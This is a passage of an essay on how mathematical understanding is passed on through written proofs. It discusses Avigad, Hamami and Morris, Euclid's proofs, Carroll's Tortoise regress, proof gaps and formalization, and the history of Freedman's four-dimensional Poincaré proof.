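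### Understanding as a set of abilities

A group is a collection of things that one can combine two at a time, subject to three rules. How a longer combination is bracketed makes no difference, one element (the identity) leaves every other unchanged, and each element has an inverse that cancels it. For example, the three reflections and three rotations (counting the one that does nothing) that put an equilateral triangle back onto itself form a group. Anyone can memorize this definition in a minute, but as Avigad points out, knowing it is not the same as understanding groups, and seeing many groups isn't enough either.

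Avigad suggests asking people what they mean when they say that someone understands a piece of mathematics. A teacher who says that a student understands groups will, if pressed, list what the student can do. The student can state the definition, give examples, tell different kinds of group apart and apply the standard theorems. She can see that the positive whole numbers don't form a group under multiplication, because no whole number times 2 gives 1. She can use Lagrange's theorem to show that no symmetry of an equilateral triangle first returns it to its starting position after exactly four repetitions, because the triangle has six symmetries and 4 does not divide 6. On Avigad's view, the teacher has claimed that the student has a range of abilities like these. The range is vague and open-ended, and it is larger for an expert than for a student. Avigad accepts this vagueness because ordinary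 talk about understanding is vague in the same way.

Avigad deliberately leaves the question of how anyone implements the abilities to cognitive scientists, computer scientists and historians. A student, a neural network and a research community might all recognize that a theorem about groups applies to some problem, but by different means. In analyzing Euclid's diagrams, he likewise did not try to explain how a reader's mind draws the inferences.

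One objection to this view is that people can perform well by luck or by rote, without understanding. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The mark of understanding*, reply that having an ability means being able to succeed across a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. A student who has memorized the proof about sums of two squares can recite it, but probably can't answer questions about a² + 2b². On their definition, a person understands something if she has sufficient abilities appropriate to it in the context. That seems right but incomplete, because most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "sufficient" and "appropriate".

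The philosopher Emily Sullivan accepts the widely held view that understanding why something is so involves abilities, such as being able to explain it. But she argues that the many people who conclude from this that understanding is a kind of know-how are equivocating on the word "ability".

Avigad deliberately leaves the question of how people acquire abilities to other disciplines. This is the more serious limitation of his account for the question of transmission, because whether a reader can gain an ability from a page depends on the answer. His account gives a good way to test whether a reader has understood a proof, but it does not predict whether reading the proof will produce that understanding.

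### Understanding as reconstructing a plan

Hamami and Morris describe the process of coming to understand, which Avigad leaves out. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of a plan as a network of intentions, in which general intentions lead to more specific ones. Someone who intends to build a house, for example, then forms intentions to dig foundations and have materials delivered. In a proof, the most general intention is to prove the theorem. The proof's author breaks this into smaller goals, and those into still smaller ones, until each is a single inference that one can simply make, and the resulting tree is the plan.

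On this account, a reader understands the proof when she has recovered its tree of goals and sub-goals and worked out for herself the decisions that produced it. She must see why a sensible person would have split a goal into the sub-goals the author chose.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show the difference. He proved that every finite list of primes leaves one out. In modern notation:

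1. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be any primes, and let N = p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 1.
2. Since N is greater than 1, some prime q divides it.
3. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1.
4. So q is not on the list.

A reader who checks these lines knows that each one follows and that the theorem is true, but she may not know why anyone would multiply the primes together and then add 1.

Someone planning Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes thinks in nearly the opposite order from the written version. She wants a prime that is missing from a given finite list. Every number above 1 has a prime factor, so she only needs to find such a number that no prime on the list divides. Multiplying the listed primes gives a number that they all divide, so none of them divides the next number. The written proof starts with that number, although she thought of it last. Hamami and Morris compare this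 to planning a flight, where the bus to the airport is one of the last things a traveller chooses but one of the first she takes.

The plan also settles a common confusion. For the lists 2; 2, 3; 2, 3, 5; and so on, N comes out as 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2311, and all of these are prime. It is tempting to conclude that Euclid had a recipe for making primes. Many textbooks add to the temptation by assuming at the start that the list contains every prime. Under that false assumption no prime divides N, so N "must" itself be prime, and a reader can correctly check this line and remember it as a fact about N. But the next case is

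2·3·5·7·11·13 + 1 = 30031 = 59 × 509.

The proof still holds because 59 and 509 are both primes missing from the list, and Euclid needed only one. A reader who has seen the plan of the proof never expected N to be prime, while one who has only checked the proof can go back over the lines and confirm that they still hold.

She can also tell which details matter. Subtracting 1 works as well as adding it, provided the result is greater than 1. Adding 2 fails whenever 2 is on the list, because the result is then even, as 30032 is. The new prime need not be larger than the old ones. For example, the list 3, 5 gives 16, whose only prime factor is 2.

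She can also adapt the argument to show that infinitely many primes are three more than a multiple of 4, as 3, 7 and 11 are. Following the plan, she looks for a number that no prime on her list divides and that must have a prime factor of this kind. Four times the product of the listed primes, minus 1, works. It is odd, so each of its prime factors is either one more or three more than a multiple of 4. They can't all be one more, because the product of such numbers is also one more than a multiple of 4, and this number is three more. For 3, 7 and 11 the number is 923, which is 13 × 71, and 71 is a new prime of the required kind.

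The obvious version for the first kind fails. Starting from 5, it gives 4·5 + 1 = 21, and both prime factors of 21, 3 and 7, are of the second kind. Using (2·5)² + 1 = 101 instead repairs it, but seeing that this always works requires a further fact about the prime factors of such numbers. She knew from the plan what to look for, but she still needed some number theory to find it.

Hamami and Morris would not count all of this as understanding the proof. They sort eleven abilities that Avigad listed in 2008 into three groups. Giving an overview, picking out the key steps and relating the proof to a simpler one belong to understanding. Giving examples and recasting the proof in other terms belong to general mathematical proficiency. Answering a sceptic's challenges and offering generalizations belong to verification. Placing generalization under verification is hard to accept, because the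 reader who found 923 did so by seeing what Euclid's product was for, and checking the proof's four lines would not have suggested it.

A larger difficulty for the account is that a person can understand a proof completely and still miss much of what there is to understand about the theorem. The algebraic proof about sums of two squares is an example. Its term 2abcd, which looked arbitrary, is part of a plan. Multiplying out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) gives four squares, (ac)², (bd)², (ad)² and (bc)², and the goal is to reduce these to two. Merging the first pair into (ac − bd)² requires a term −2abcd, and merging the second into (ad + bc)² requires +2abcd, so the extra terms cancel. They also cancel with the signs reversed, which gives (ac + bd)² + (ad − bc)² and explains why 65 is both 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². A reader who works this out has reconstructed the whole plan. By Hamami and Morris's definition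 she understands the proof fully, even if she has never heard of the Gaussian integers and has no reason to suspect that a² + b² factors.

### Proofs that explain

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner distinguished proofs that explain their theorems from proofs that only establish them. In his view, an explanatory proof shows that the result depends on a characteristic property of the objects involved, so that one can change the property and see how the theorem changes. The proof with Gaussian integers easily meets this criterion, as its extension to a² + 2b² showed.

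But one can vary the algebraic proof too. The product of a² + 2b² and c² + 2d² is (ac − 2bd)² + 2(ad + bc)², and a patient reader could find this by completing squares. The proofs differ in how evident the dependence is, and that varies with the reader. Avigad adds that mathematicians value proofs for simplicity, generality and depth as well as for explaining, and a proof can help people understand in any of these ways. Steiner's distinction is still useful because it separates understanding why a theorem holds from understanding how somebody proved it.

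### Intuition as part of understanding

In *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, D'Alessandro and Stevens define mature intuition as a capacity for inference that is fast, fluent, reliable and insightful. Speed distinguishes it from a plan or an explanation, neither of which has to come quickly to mind. "Fluent" means that the inference takes little conscious effort at the time, even if the person spent years preparing for it. "Reliable" rules out beginners' hunches, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. "Insightful" means that the intuition often points to truths that are not obvious, as well as saving routine checks.

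Their example of intuition improving is a trainee teacher they call Alexandria, whom Stevens interviewed four times, for 75 to 120 minutes each. Alexandria was good at picturing how quantities change together. She imagined a growing cylinder and saw that equal increases in height add equal strips of surface, and that on a cone the strips get larger. Stevens then asked about a cap cut from a sphere, growing from a point to a hemisphere. Alexandria pictured the strips and concluded that they get larger too, but they are all equal. The strips get longer towards the equator and narrower as the surface gets steeper, and these effects cancel exactly. On a sphere of radius 10 cm, each centimetre of height adds about 63 square centimetres.

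Alexandria's judgement was fast and fluent but wrong. Later in the interviews she began to reason from the structure of the area formula, asking which quantities vary and which stay fixed, and her quick judgements became more dependable. The written formula helped correct her intuition, but she is only one student, and D'Alessandro and Stevens say that nobody yet has a validated way to measure how mature a person's intuition is.

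D'Alessandro and Stevens use their definition to argue against a view they call epistemicism, on which how well someone understands a subject depends entirely on what she knows and believes, and how confidently. In one example, Yann and Zev take the same calculus course and learn exactly the same facts, but Yann can quickly spot a promising method for an unfamiliar integral, while Zev has little sense of where to begin. D'Alessandro and Stevens say that Yann understands calculus better. They also describe a more extreme pair of imaginary AI systems. Alpha has no stored mathematical beliefs but gets a strong and usually correct feeling about any question put to it. Omega knows every mathematical fact and how the facts are related, but finds none of them compelling. They hold that Alpha understands something and that Omega's understanding is incomplete.

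A defender of epistemicism can reply that Yann knows more than Zev, since he is disposed to give the right answers. D'Alessandro and Stevens answer that a disposition to form a belief is not yet a belief. Before Yann sees the integral, he isn't ready to act as if he knew its answer. The defender can also say that such cases are too artificial to matter in practice. D'Alessandro and Stevens respond with the example of Magnus Carlsen, a chess player famous for his intuition. By one estimate, Carlsen had 18 years of practice when Alexander Grischuk had 26 and Vladimir Kramnik had 33, yet he ranked above both. D'Alessandro and Stevens think it unlikely that he had accumulated more knowledge than the other two players.

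The chess case is weaker than it looks, because years of practice are a poor measure of what a player has learned. Psychologists often explain chess intuition by the large number of patterns that strong players remember. If remembering a pattern counts as knowing something, Carlsen may well have known more. The case of Yann and Zev is stronger, but an epistemicist could still say that Yann only uses his understanding more easily. If Zev could solve every integral that Yann can when given a week, he would be worse to do calculus with, but it isn't obvious that he would understand less.

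However that dispute is settled, two people given the same facts may not end up equally capable. Yann and Zev took the same course, so the difference between them is not an argument for personal contact. If the course consisted of lectures, the lectures were not enough for Zev, and if it consisted of a textbook, the textbook was enough for Yann.

### The Tortoise's notebook

A much older argument seems to show that no set of written statements could ever be enough. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published it as a short comic dialogue in *Mind* in 1895. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to it in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. The Tortoise takes a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

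(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) Therefore those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B and asks Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Achilles says that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise has not accepted that, so Achilles asks him to grant it as a further premise: (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.
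2. The Tortoise grants C, and Achilles writes it down. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but he still does not accept Z.
3. Achilles says that anyone who accepts all three must accept Z. That is another "if" statement, so he writes it down too: (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.
4. The Tortoise grants D and still does not accept Z. Achilles needs E, and so on without end. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles has written more than a thousand steps.

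In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", Achilles keeps adding a rule of inference to the argument as another premise, but someone still has to reason from the premises. Logicians therefore distinguish rules from axioms. The rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q" is an instruction for writing the next line of a proof, and stating the instruction as another line does not carry it out. So a reader needs at least one skill, the ability to apply a rule, to follow any written argument, and no further writing can remove that need.

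The philosopher Peter Winch drew a much larger conclusion from the regress. In a passage quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, he wrote that learning to infer "is learning to do something", which is surely right, and went on to suggest that explicit precepts can never sum up a form of human activity. That broader claim does not follow from the regress, because the skill that the Tortoise refuses to exercise may be tiny. Programmers give a proof assistant the same skill in a few lines of code, and it then checks formal proofs of any length. The code has to be run, since a printout can't check a proof, but stopping the regress takes only something that applies the rule, not years of training or a shared background.

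The regress also gives no reason to prefer conversation to text. Achilles and the Tortoise are talking face to face, with months available, and Achilles is free to ask anything. If the Tortoise won't draw the inference, a colleague explaining it at a blackboard can't help him any more than a book can.

Carroll's regress counts against the crude view that understanding a subject means having an attitude to every relevant proposition, including propositions about how the others fit together. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove point out that the regress could make the list of propositions infinite. They see avoiding this problem as an advantage of treating understanding as an ability, since a person can respond correctly without having stored every statement that describes what she is doing.

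### Stating a skill and acquiring it

People who say that mathematical understanding cannot be written down may mean that nobody can state it, or that a reader would not acquire it by being told. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the other.

A keyboard chart shows exactly where a typist's fingers should go, but nobody learns to type by reading it. Yann's skill at recognizing a promising method may be similar, in that it can be put into words but Zev can't acquire it just by being told. Somebody could write out the signs Yann relies on, and Zev might learn them all and still be slow, because fluency comes with use.

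Euclid's readers learned to make inferences from diagrams, although nobody before Manders could have told them the rule behind those inferences. Many of them had teachers, but they were also working through a book, and worked examples can pass on a habit that the writer has never put into words. A textbook can also set exercises, which make the reader practice the skill. So a reader may be able to learn a skill from text even if it can't be learned by being told.

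Plans seem much easier to state than fluency is. Hamami and Morris's main example is James McKay's very short proof, published in 1959, of a theorem due to Cauchy. The theorem says that if a prime p divides the size of a finite group, then p also divides the number of elements x with xᵖ = 1, where 1 is the identity. McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1. If the group has n elements, there are nᵖ⁻¹ such lists, because one can choose the first p − 1 entries freely and they determine the last. Moving the first entry of a list to the end gives another such list. Because p is prime, repeating this move produces p different lists unless all the entries are equal. The lists whose entries are not all equal therefore fall into sets of p, so their number is a multiple of p. Since nᵖ⁻¹ is also a multiple of p, so is the number of remaining lists. These lists each repeat a single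 element x, and they correspond exactly to the solutions of xᵖ = 1.

A student can check this fairly easily and still be baffled about why anyone would think of such lists. But McKay put four sentences before the proof about the case where p is 2, asking the reader to picture the group's multiplication table. Each row contains the identity exactly once. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so the identities off the main diagonal come in pairs. In a group of even size, this leaves an even number on the diagonal, where each marks a solution of x² = 1. For the six movements of the triangle, two identities lie off the diagonal, because the two rotations that move the triangle cancel each other. The other four lie on the diagonal and belong to the three reflections and the movement that does nothing.

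McKay's lists generalize the entries in the table from products of two elements to products of p elements, and his batches of p generalize the pairs. A reader who follows this knows where the proof came from. Hamami and Morris argue that these sentences, which take up less space than the proof, supply exactly what a puzzled reader lacks, though they analysed the text and did not test it on readers.

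Their definition still requires the reader to reproduce the decisions herself. McKay can describe the table, but neither he nor a colleague explaining the proof in person can see for her that it suggests the lists, though the colleague might notice sooner that she hasn't seen it.

### Breaking a proof into lemmas

Explaining a plan usually means dividing the proof into parts, even though Poincaré complained about readers who see only separate steps. Avigad (2017), in *Modularity in mathematics*, argues that such division is one of the main ways people make mathematics intelligible. He takes the idea from engineering, where a system is modular if its parts have few connections between them and each can be used without knowing how it works inside. In mathematics the parts are definitions and lemmas, which are smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. Readers need only a lemma's statement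 to use it, so they can ignore its proof.

Euclid's argument comes apart neatly:

Lemma 1. Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.

Lemma 2. No prime divides both a number and the next number.

Given these two lemmas, the theorem needs only one more idea, applying them to the product of the listed primes and the number after it. A reader can accept the first lemma without remembering why it is true and concentrate on how the two lemmas fit together. In his later chapter, Avigad compares the reader to a worker assembling a machine at a small table, who fetches each component when it is needed and then puts it away. *Modularity in mathematics* records a stronger view, common among people who study complex systems, that nobody can adequately understand a sufficiently complicated system without a modular description. *Abstraction Boundaries and Spec Driven Development in Pure Mathematics*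 (2024) makes a similar argument about research with a proof assistant.

This counts against a simple version of the claim that understanding is lost when a proof is cut into pieces. A reader can check each of Euclid's two small lemmas separately, and together they show the plan better than the four lines did. But dividing a proof helps only if the pieces mean something. If every line of the algebra about sums of two squares were made into a lemma, the reader would understand the proof no better than Poincaré's spectator understands the chess game.

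Avigad observes that mathematicians often rewrite a finished proof, separating out definitions and lemmas that they did not have when they found it. In the nineteenth century, Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof that ideals (a generalization of whole numbers) factor uniquely, reorganizing the theory as he went. If this is typical, someone who does not yet understand a proof will have difficulty choosing its lemmas, but may learn a great deal from lemmas that someone else has chosen.

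## What a written proof leaves to the reader

However well an author divides a proof into lemmas, the proof of each lemma will skip steps the author expects readers to supply. If readers needed only those steps to get from checking a proof to understanding it, a longer text would be enough. Euclid's exterior angle theorem is a good test of this because logicians have written out exactly what he omitted.

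### One unstated step in Euclid

Take any triangle ABC and extend the side BC past C to a point D. Proposition 16 of Book I of the *Elements* states that the exterior angle ACD is greater than the angle at A, and also greater than the angle at B. To draw a case, put B at (0, 0), C at (6, 0), A at (2, 6) and D at (9, 0). For the angle at A, the proof in Avigad's modern wording runs roughly as follows:

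1. Let E be the midpoint of AC. Draw the line from B to E and continue it to F, so that EF is as long as BE. Join C to F.
2. In triangles ABE and CFE, AE equals CE and BE equals FE. The angles between those sides are equal too, because they lie opposite each other where two lines cross. So the triangles are congruent.
3. Therefore angle BAC equals angle ACF.
4. Angle ACD is clearly greater than angle ACF.
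5. Therefore angle ACD is greater than angle BAC.

In the example, E is (4, 3) and F is (8, 6). The angle at A and its copy at C are both about 52 degrees, and the exterior angle is about 124 degrees.

Only step 4 lacks a full justification. Heath's translation cites the principle that the whole is greater than the part, but this justifies the step only if F lies inside angle ACD. Euclid does not prove that it does, so the reader has to see this in the drawing.

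The omission matters, because the step is false on a sphere, where great circles serve as straight lines. Suppose B is at the North Pole and A and C are on the equator. D is due south of C. E is also on the equator, so extending BE by its own length puts F at the South Pole. Steps 1 to 3 still work, but F now lies on CD, so angles ACF and ACD are the same right angle. The angle at A is also a right angle, so the theorem fails.

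Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008), in *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, supply rules that cover the step. Line AC crosses segment BF at E and segment BD at C, so F and D are both on the opposite side of AC from B, and therefore on the same side as each other. The straight lines from C through E to A and from B through E to F start on line BC and never meet it again, so A and F are both on the same side of BC as E. F is therefore inside angle ACD. By a further rule, angle ACD is the sum of ACF and FCD, so it is greater than ACF. On the sphere, the rule that fails is the one about never meeting again, since two great circles through the North Pole meet again at the South Pole.

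So a few extra lines of text can state what Euclid's readers took from the drawing. In this case, at least, questions with checkable answers, such as whether F and D are on the same side of AC, could also lead a reader to supply what the text left out.

Readers need to know which features of a drawing they may use. Suppose c and d lie on opposite sides of the line through a and b, and someone joins them. The new line must cross the old one between c and d. In many drawings it will also cross between a and b, but nothing in the construction requires that. Avigad and colleagues tried this informally on friends and relatives who were not mathematicians, and the expected answers were not at all obvious to them. They concluded that people have to learn part of this skill.

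The extra lines don't explain why Euclid bisected AC, either. He wanted a copy of the angle at A beside the exterior angle so he could compare the two. A reader can work out this plan about as easily from the five steps as from the longer version.

### Who has the missing steps

The philosopher Don Fallis classified gaps in proofs by what the author has done. Hamami sets out Fallis's definitions in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. A gap is "enthymematic" if the author had a full sequence of steps in mind but did not state all of it. It is "untraversed" if the author never tried to verify directly that each step follows from earlier ones by basic inferences. It is "inferential" if the sequence the author had in mind is not a proof.

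The kind of gap in a proof matters for transmission because authors can pass on only what they know. If the author worked out a step but left it out, which is called an enthymematic gap, a reader can get the missing lines by asking. If the author took the step on a colleague's word, the reader may have to find the colleague, much as people at Berkeley sent Thurston to someone else when they couldn't explain a result themselves. If nobody in the field has gone through the steps, asking won't help, and somebody has to work them out.

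The word "clearly" looks the same in all of these cases. Referees catch some of the bad ones, but Greiffenhagen, who drew on 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals, reports that it is surprisingly difficult to check whether an argument is a proof. Referees also don't work through every step. In *Rigour and Proof*, Tatton-Brown (2023) cites interviews by Line Andersen suggesting that an experienced referee may pass over an unsurprising claim if the reasoning for it looks like the right sort.

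Step 4 of Euclid's proof doesn't fit any of Fallis's categories well. As far as anyone knows, Euclid had no further steps in mind, and by the standards of his time he had made no mistake. Hamami adds a category for such cases, "rigorization gaps", in which later mathematicians no longer accept a form of inference that earlier ones allowed.

Euclid left larger gaps as well. In Proposition 35 he shows that two parallelograms on the same base and between the same parallel lines have equal areas, but his argument covers only one of three possible arrangements, and the other two need separate proofs. Proclus spent much of his fifth-century commentary on Book I supplying cases that Euclid had omitted. Avigad and colleagues did not try to formalize this habit, and remarked that there is "no reasonable syntactic account" of leaving something to the reader.

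### Is a written proof shorthand for a formal one?

If people can fill every gap as they filled the one at step 4, a written proof might be just a formal proof with lines missing. Saunders Mac Lane held a similar view, describing a proof in practice as a sketch detailed enough "to make possible a routine translation" into a formal one. On this view, papers transmit more than they seem to, because the text and the rules of logic together determine everything the author left out.

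This is a strong form of the Standard View, which Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians. He formulated it precisely and found it easier to defend than its critics suggest, though he concedes that it depends on assumptions about how mathematicians judge proofs, and that evidence could count against them. He compares the translation to compiling, in which a computer turns a program written for people into machine code. Five years earlier, he had observed that people who formalize proofs almost never find the work routine.

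In a 2020 paper, Avigad defended the Standard View against the objection that formal proofs are long and fragile. He described how mathematicians write proofs that survive small mistakes. They isolate the critical information, arrange the argument so that errors show, and rely on having several ways to reach the same lemma. He compared judging a proof to following the plot of *Pride and Prejudice*, which readers do reliably even though they could not say how many times the letter p occurs in the book.

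In *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, Brendan Larvor replied that Avigad's observations are good, but that they explain the reliability of written proofs without appealing to formal ones. An opponent of the Standard View could therefore accept them all. One such opponent, the mathematician Yehuda Rav, held that written proofs contain moves specific to their subject, which nobody can recast in formal logic without loss. Larvor makes the more modest claim that people can translate written proofs into formal ones, but that the translation is creative work.

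His example, taken from Timothy Gowers, is that given any two potatoes, one can draw a closed loop on each so that the loops have the same size and shape. One can prove this by imagining one potato pushed partly into the other and looking at where the skins cross.

Most people can follow the argument about two intersecting potatoes in a few seconds. To formalize it, somebody has to define a potato's surface, specify how to position the two potatoes, and prove that their surfaces cross in a closed loop. A reader who pictures the potatoes does none of this. Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, argued that such proofs depend on their content as well as their logical form.

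Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formalization in Lean, describes a similar experience. Mathematicians regard it as obvious that grouping does not matter when they multiply several matrices, because a matrix can represent a function and grouping does not matter when functions are composed. They switch between matrices and functions without comment. Buzzard says that some of the proofs his group writes in Lean only show that "humans are behaving correctly" when they make such switches.

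Larvor seems right that the translation takes creative work, which counts against the idea that the text already contains everything the reader needs. But this doesn't show that the rest can't be written down. Manders's observation about diagrams was creative, but once he had made it, others could turn it into rules for a proof checker. The potatoes suggest that adding text has a different limit, since the formal version would be much longer than the original and most readers would learn less from it.

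### More detail, and what it does not supply

Tatton-Brown approaches the dispute by asking how students learn to recognize valid steps. Beginners work through proofs that state nearly every step. For example, they prove that the square of any nonzero number a is positive. Either a or −a is positive, and the product of two positive numbers is positive. Since a² equals both a × a and (−a) × (−a), it is positive either way.

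Some months later, students read a proof that covers one of two similar cases and leaves the other to them. About a year after that, they meet the phrase "it is easily seen". A student who doubts a compressed step can check it by proving it in the more detailed style she already knows. With practice, she learns to recognize such steps without writing out the proof.

On this account, readers judge a proof without thinking about formal proofs. Tatton-Brown nevertheless argues that every rigorous proof is formalizable in principle, because each style of writing rests on a more detailed one, down to explicit rules of logic. Rav had objected that filling in steps has no reason to end. If someone justifies the step from A to B by inserting an intermediate claim, a sceptic can ask for a justification of the step from A to that claim, and so on. Tatton-Brown replies that the process does end, because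 an inserted step has to be simpler than the one it explains. As a crude upper bound, he guesses that a terse research article might go through five stages of expansion, each making it twenty times longer. The result would be 3.2 million times the original length, which is unwieldy but would still fit on a hard drive.

Human readers need far less expansion. Perelman's three papers of 2002 and 2003 proved the Poincaré conjecture in about 70 pages, and teams of mathematicians, corresponding with him, took three years to verify the proof. A later book by John Morgan and Gang Tian explains it to graduate students in 521 pages.

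Mathematicians can settle a dispute about a proof by expanding the disputed step. Someone who doubts the step asks for more detail, and then for more detail about that, until the step is plainly right or somebody finds the mistake. These questions are explicit and have checkable answers, and they work well for deciding whether a proof is correct.

Written steps work less well for understanding. Tatton-Brown points out that a very detailed argument can still be difficult because it is too long or the author has not explained the strategy. In *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen describe a paper by a PhD student, Adam, and his supervisor, Thomas. Adam knew the subject and had good presentation skills, but he had never written a research paper for mathematicians. His first draft was very detailed and probably did not lack steps, yet the two spent two years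 revising it. Andersen and colleagues report that the proofs in the finished paper are written for two types of validation, and that a reader can easily switch between them.

### Convincing a stranger

*Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (D'Alessandro, 2023) discusses transferability, Easwaran's standard for how much a proof must give its readers. It requires that the proof, together with what an expert already knows, be enough to convince her, so that she doesn't have to trust the author.

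This explains why mathematicians accept long proofs with skipped steps but generally reject probabilistic ones. To test whether a large odd number is prime, one can choose smaller numbers at random and do a quick calculation with each. A prime passes with every choice, but a composite number fails with at least three quarters of them, so its chance of passing fifty random tests is less than one in 10³⁰. Few long proofs are that reliable, but a reader who sees fifty passes in a paper can't tell whether the author chose the numbers at random. For example, 2047 is 23 × 89 but passes the test with 2, and an author could report only the choices that pass. The reader would have to trust the author or run the test again.

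Transferability is a demanding standard, since many published proofs contain mistakes. D'Alessandro contrasts it with fixability. A proof is fixable if other experts can correct its mistakes without devising significant new mathematics. Tatton-Brown thought the classification of finite simple groups was practically certain to contain errors because of its enormous length, but still counted it as a proof in this looser sense.

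Silvia De Toffoli holds that a mathematician is justified in believing a theorem only if they have an argument that others can share and check, a standard she calls shareability. She calls such an argument a simil-proof and allows that it may be wrong. Alfred Kempe published an argument in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. On De Toffoli's account, people who had checked Kempe's argument carefully could be justified in believing the theorem, although they had no proof of it. Someone with only a private conviction would not be justified, however reliable that conviction was.

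In practice, readers don't judge the text alone. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) asked nine mathematicians to evaluate six arguments, attributing some to fellow mathematicians and some to undergraduates, and varying the attribution for identical arguments. Most of the mathematicians accepted arguments they believed were a colleague's, but were more critical of the same arguments when they thought a student had written them. This may be sensible, since a colleague could probably supply a missing step, while a student may not know it is missing. But it means the readers relied partly on trust, which Easwaran's standard is supposed to make unnecessary.

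A long proof also raises the question of how reading it convinces anybody. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, note that if each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a proof of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. They simulated a reader who gains confidence in a claim both from the claims that support it and from those that depend on it. The simulation used 48 proofs from the proof assistant Coq and five they coded by hand. At reasonable error rates, the reader's confidence in the whole proof jumped to near certainty if the two sources of support were well balanced.

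No human readers took part, so this shows only that conviction could arise in this way. If it does, people become convinced of a long proof partly by seeing how its parts fit together, which is close to Avigad's suggestion that they trust proofs by understanding them. But this may involve little understanding, since a reader in the model can become certain of a theorem without knowing why anyone chose to prove it that way.

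Transferability can be reconciled with Thurston's complaints about papers, because it allows for what the expert already knows. An author can rely on shared background as heavily as Thurston did in his papers on foliations and still meet the standard, as long as experts with that background become convinced. But mathematicians expect the text to be enough to convince them, even when it isn't enough for understanding. By Easwaran's standard, an author who leaves a crucial step out of a paper and offers to explain it in person has not given an acceptable proof, even if the explanation is excellent. The algebraic proof about sums of two squares easily meets the standard, although it leaves most readers wondering where 2abcd came from.

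## Mathematical communities where understanding spread, faded or stalled

In 1982 mathematicians accepted a paper by Michael Freedman that fell well short of Easwaran's standard. They accepted it because it proved one of the most famous conjectures in topology and because a few experts had talked through the argument with him. Over the next forty years, understanding of the proof nearly disappeared and then recovered. The classification of the finite simple groups and Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture are similarly well documented, with good records of who wrote what and who talked to whom.

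### Freedman's discs

Freedman proved the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any four-dimensional space that resembles a sphere in a certain loose sense is homeomorphic to the sphere, meaning one can match their points continuously in both directions.

A picture with fewer dimensions helps explain the main difficulty. If a curve crosses a straight line going up and again coming down, the curve and the line enclose a flat disc between the crossings. The first crossing counts as −1 and the second as +1, so the total is zero. Sliding the curve back across the disc removes both crossings. Freedman needed to separate surfaces in four dimensions in the same way, but there the discs tend to cross themselves. In the 1970s Andrew Casson had proposed removing each of these crossings with another disc, which may also cross itself and need a third, and so on forever. Casson showed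 that the resulting infinite tower is loosely equivalent to a disc, but did not show that it is homeomorphic to one.

Freedman worked on this from 1974 to 1981. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021), he barely talked to anyone about it except an older colleague, Robert Edwards. He found that he could build almost all of the tower and almost all of the disc from the same pieces, but then had to prove that the leftover regions made no difference.

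*Freedman's Hard Decomposition Theorem* states the result that Edwards had to grasp. It concerns a continuous map from a ball onto itself that leaves the boundary unchanged but crushes some sets inside to single points. If only finitely many of the crushed sets exceed any given size, and the points they go to lie on a well-behaved arc, then homeomorphisms, which crush nothing, can approximate the map as closely as one likes.

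That statement fits in a paragraph, but in August 1981 some of the best topologists in the world took several days to see that Freedman's argument worked. Freedman sent a 20-page handwritten outline to about ten of them and lectured to them on two consecutive evenings in San Diego. Edwards recalled that everyone found the talks incomprehensible. Several people stayed on, and after two more days of conversation Edwards understood enough to test the argument himself. He became convinced on Saturday 29 August and then helped convince the others.

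This is good evidence for part of what Thurston said about talks and conversations. The lecture failed even though the listeners were experts and had an outline, whereas the conversation worked. But Edwards had been Freedman's mentor for years, so he started with more background than a stranger would have.

The *Journal of Differential Geometry* then asked Edwards to referee the paper. He was writing a page of notes for each page of the proof, and the editors kept telephoning. He eventually assured them that the paper was correct, though he knew he had not had time to check it fully. They published what was still essentially the outline.

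In 1990 Freedman and Frank Quinn published a book meant to make the proof more accessible. Quinn wrote most of it, three years before he and Jaffe criticized Thurston for leaving proofs incomplete. But the book assumed background that almost nobody had, and Quanta Magazine judges it hardly more readable than the paper. Part of the book also needed a later correction. *Embedding surfaces in 4-manifolds* (2022) warns that "the uninitiated" can find it hard to assemble a correct proof of one related theorem from the book and that correction.

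Meanwhile, topologists assumed that the discs exist and used the theorem to prove many other results about four-dimensional spaces without going through its proof. Fewer young people chose to work with the proof itself, and Freedman came to believe that nobody under 40 knew it. Peter Teichner, who had learned it from him in the early 1990s, said that people could still learn it from someone who understood it, but not from the written sources.

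Teichner organized the rescue, and in 2013 he had Freedman lecture for a semester, by video from California, to 50 young mathematicians gathered in Bonn. Stefan Behrens led the effort to turn the lectures into notes. In 2016 he, Mark Powell and others lectured from the notes, and over the next five years a team of 20 authors expanded them into a book of almost 500 pages. They corrected a few errors in the original arguments and added an introduction to the older area of topology that Freedman had used. They also explained the proof first in outline, then in more detail, and then in full. Some of the people involved have since used the ideas in new research, and *Constructing locally flat surfaces in 4-manifolds* (2024) cites the book as the fuller explanation of the 1990 proof.

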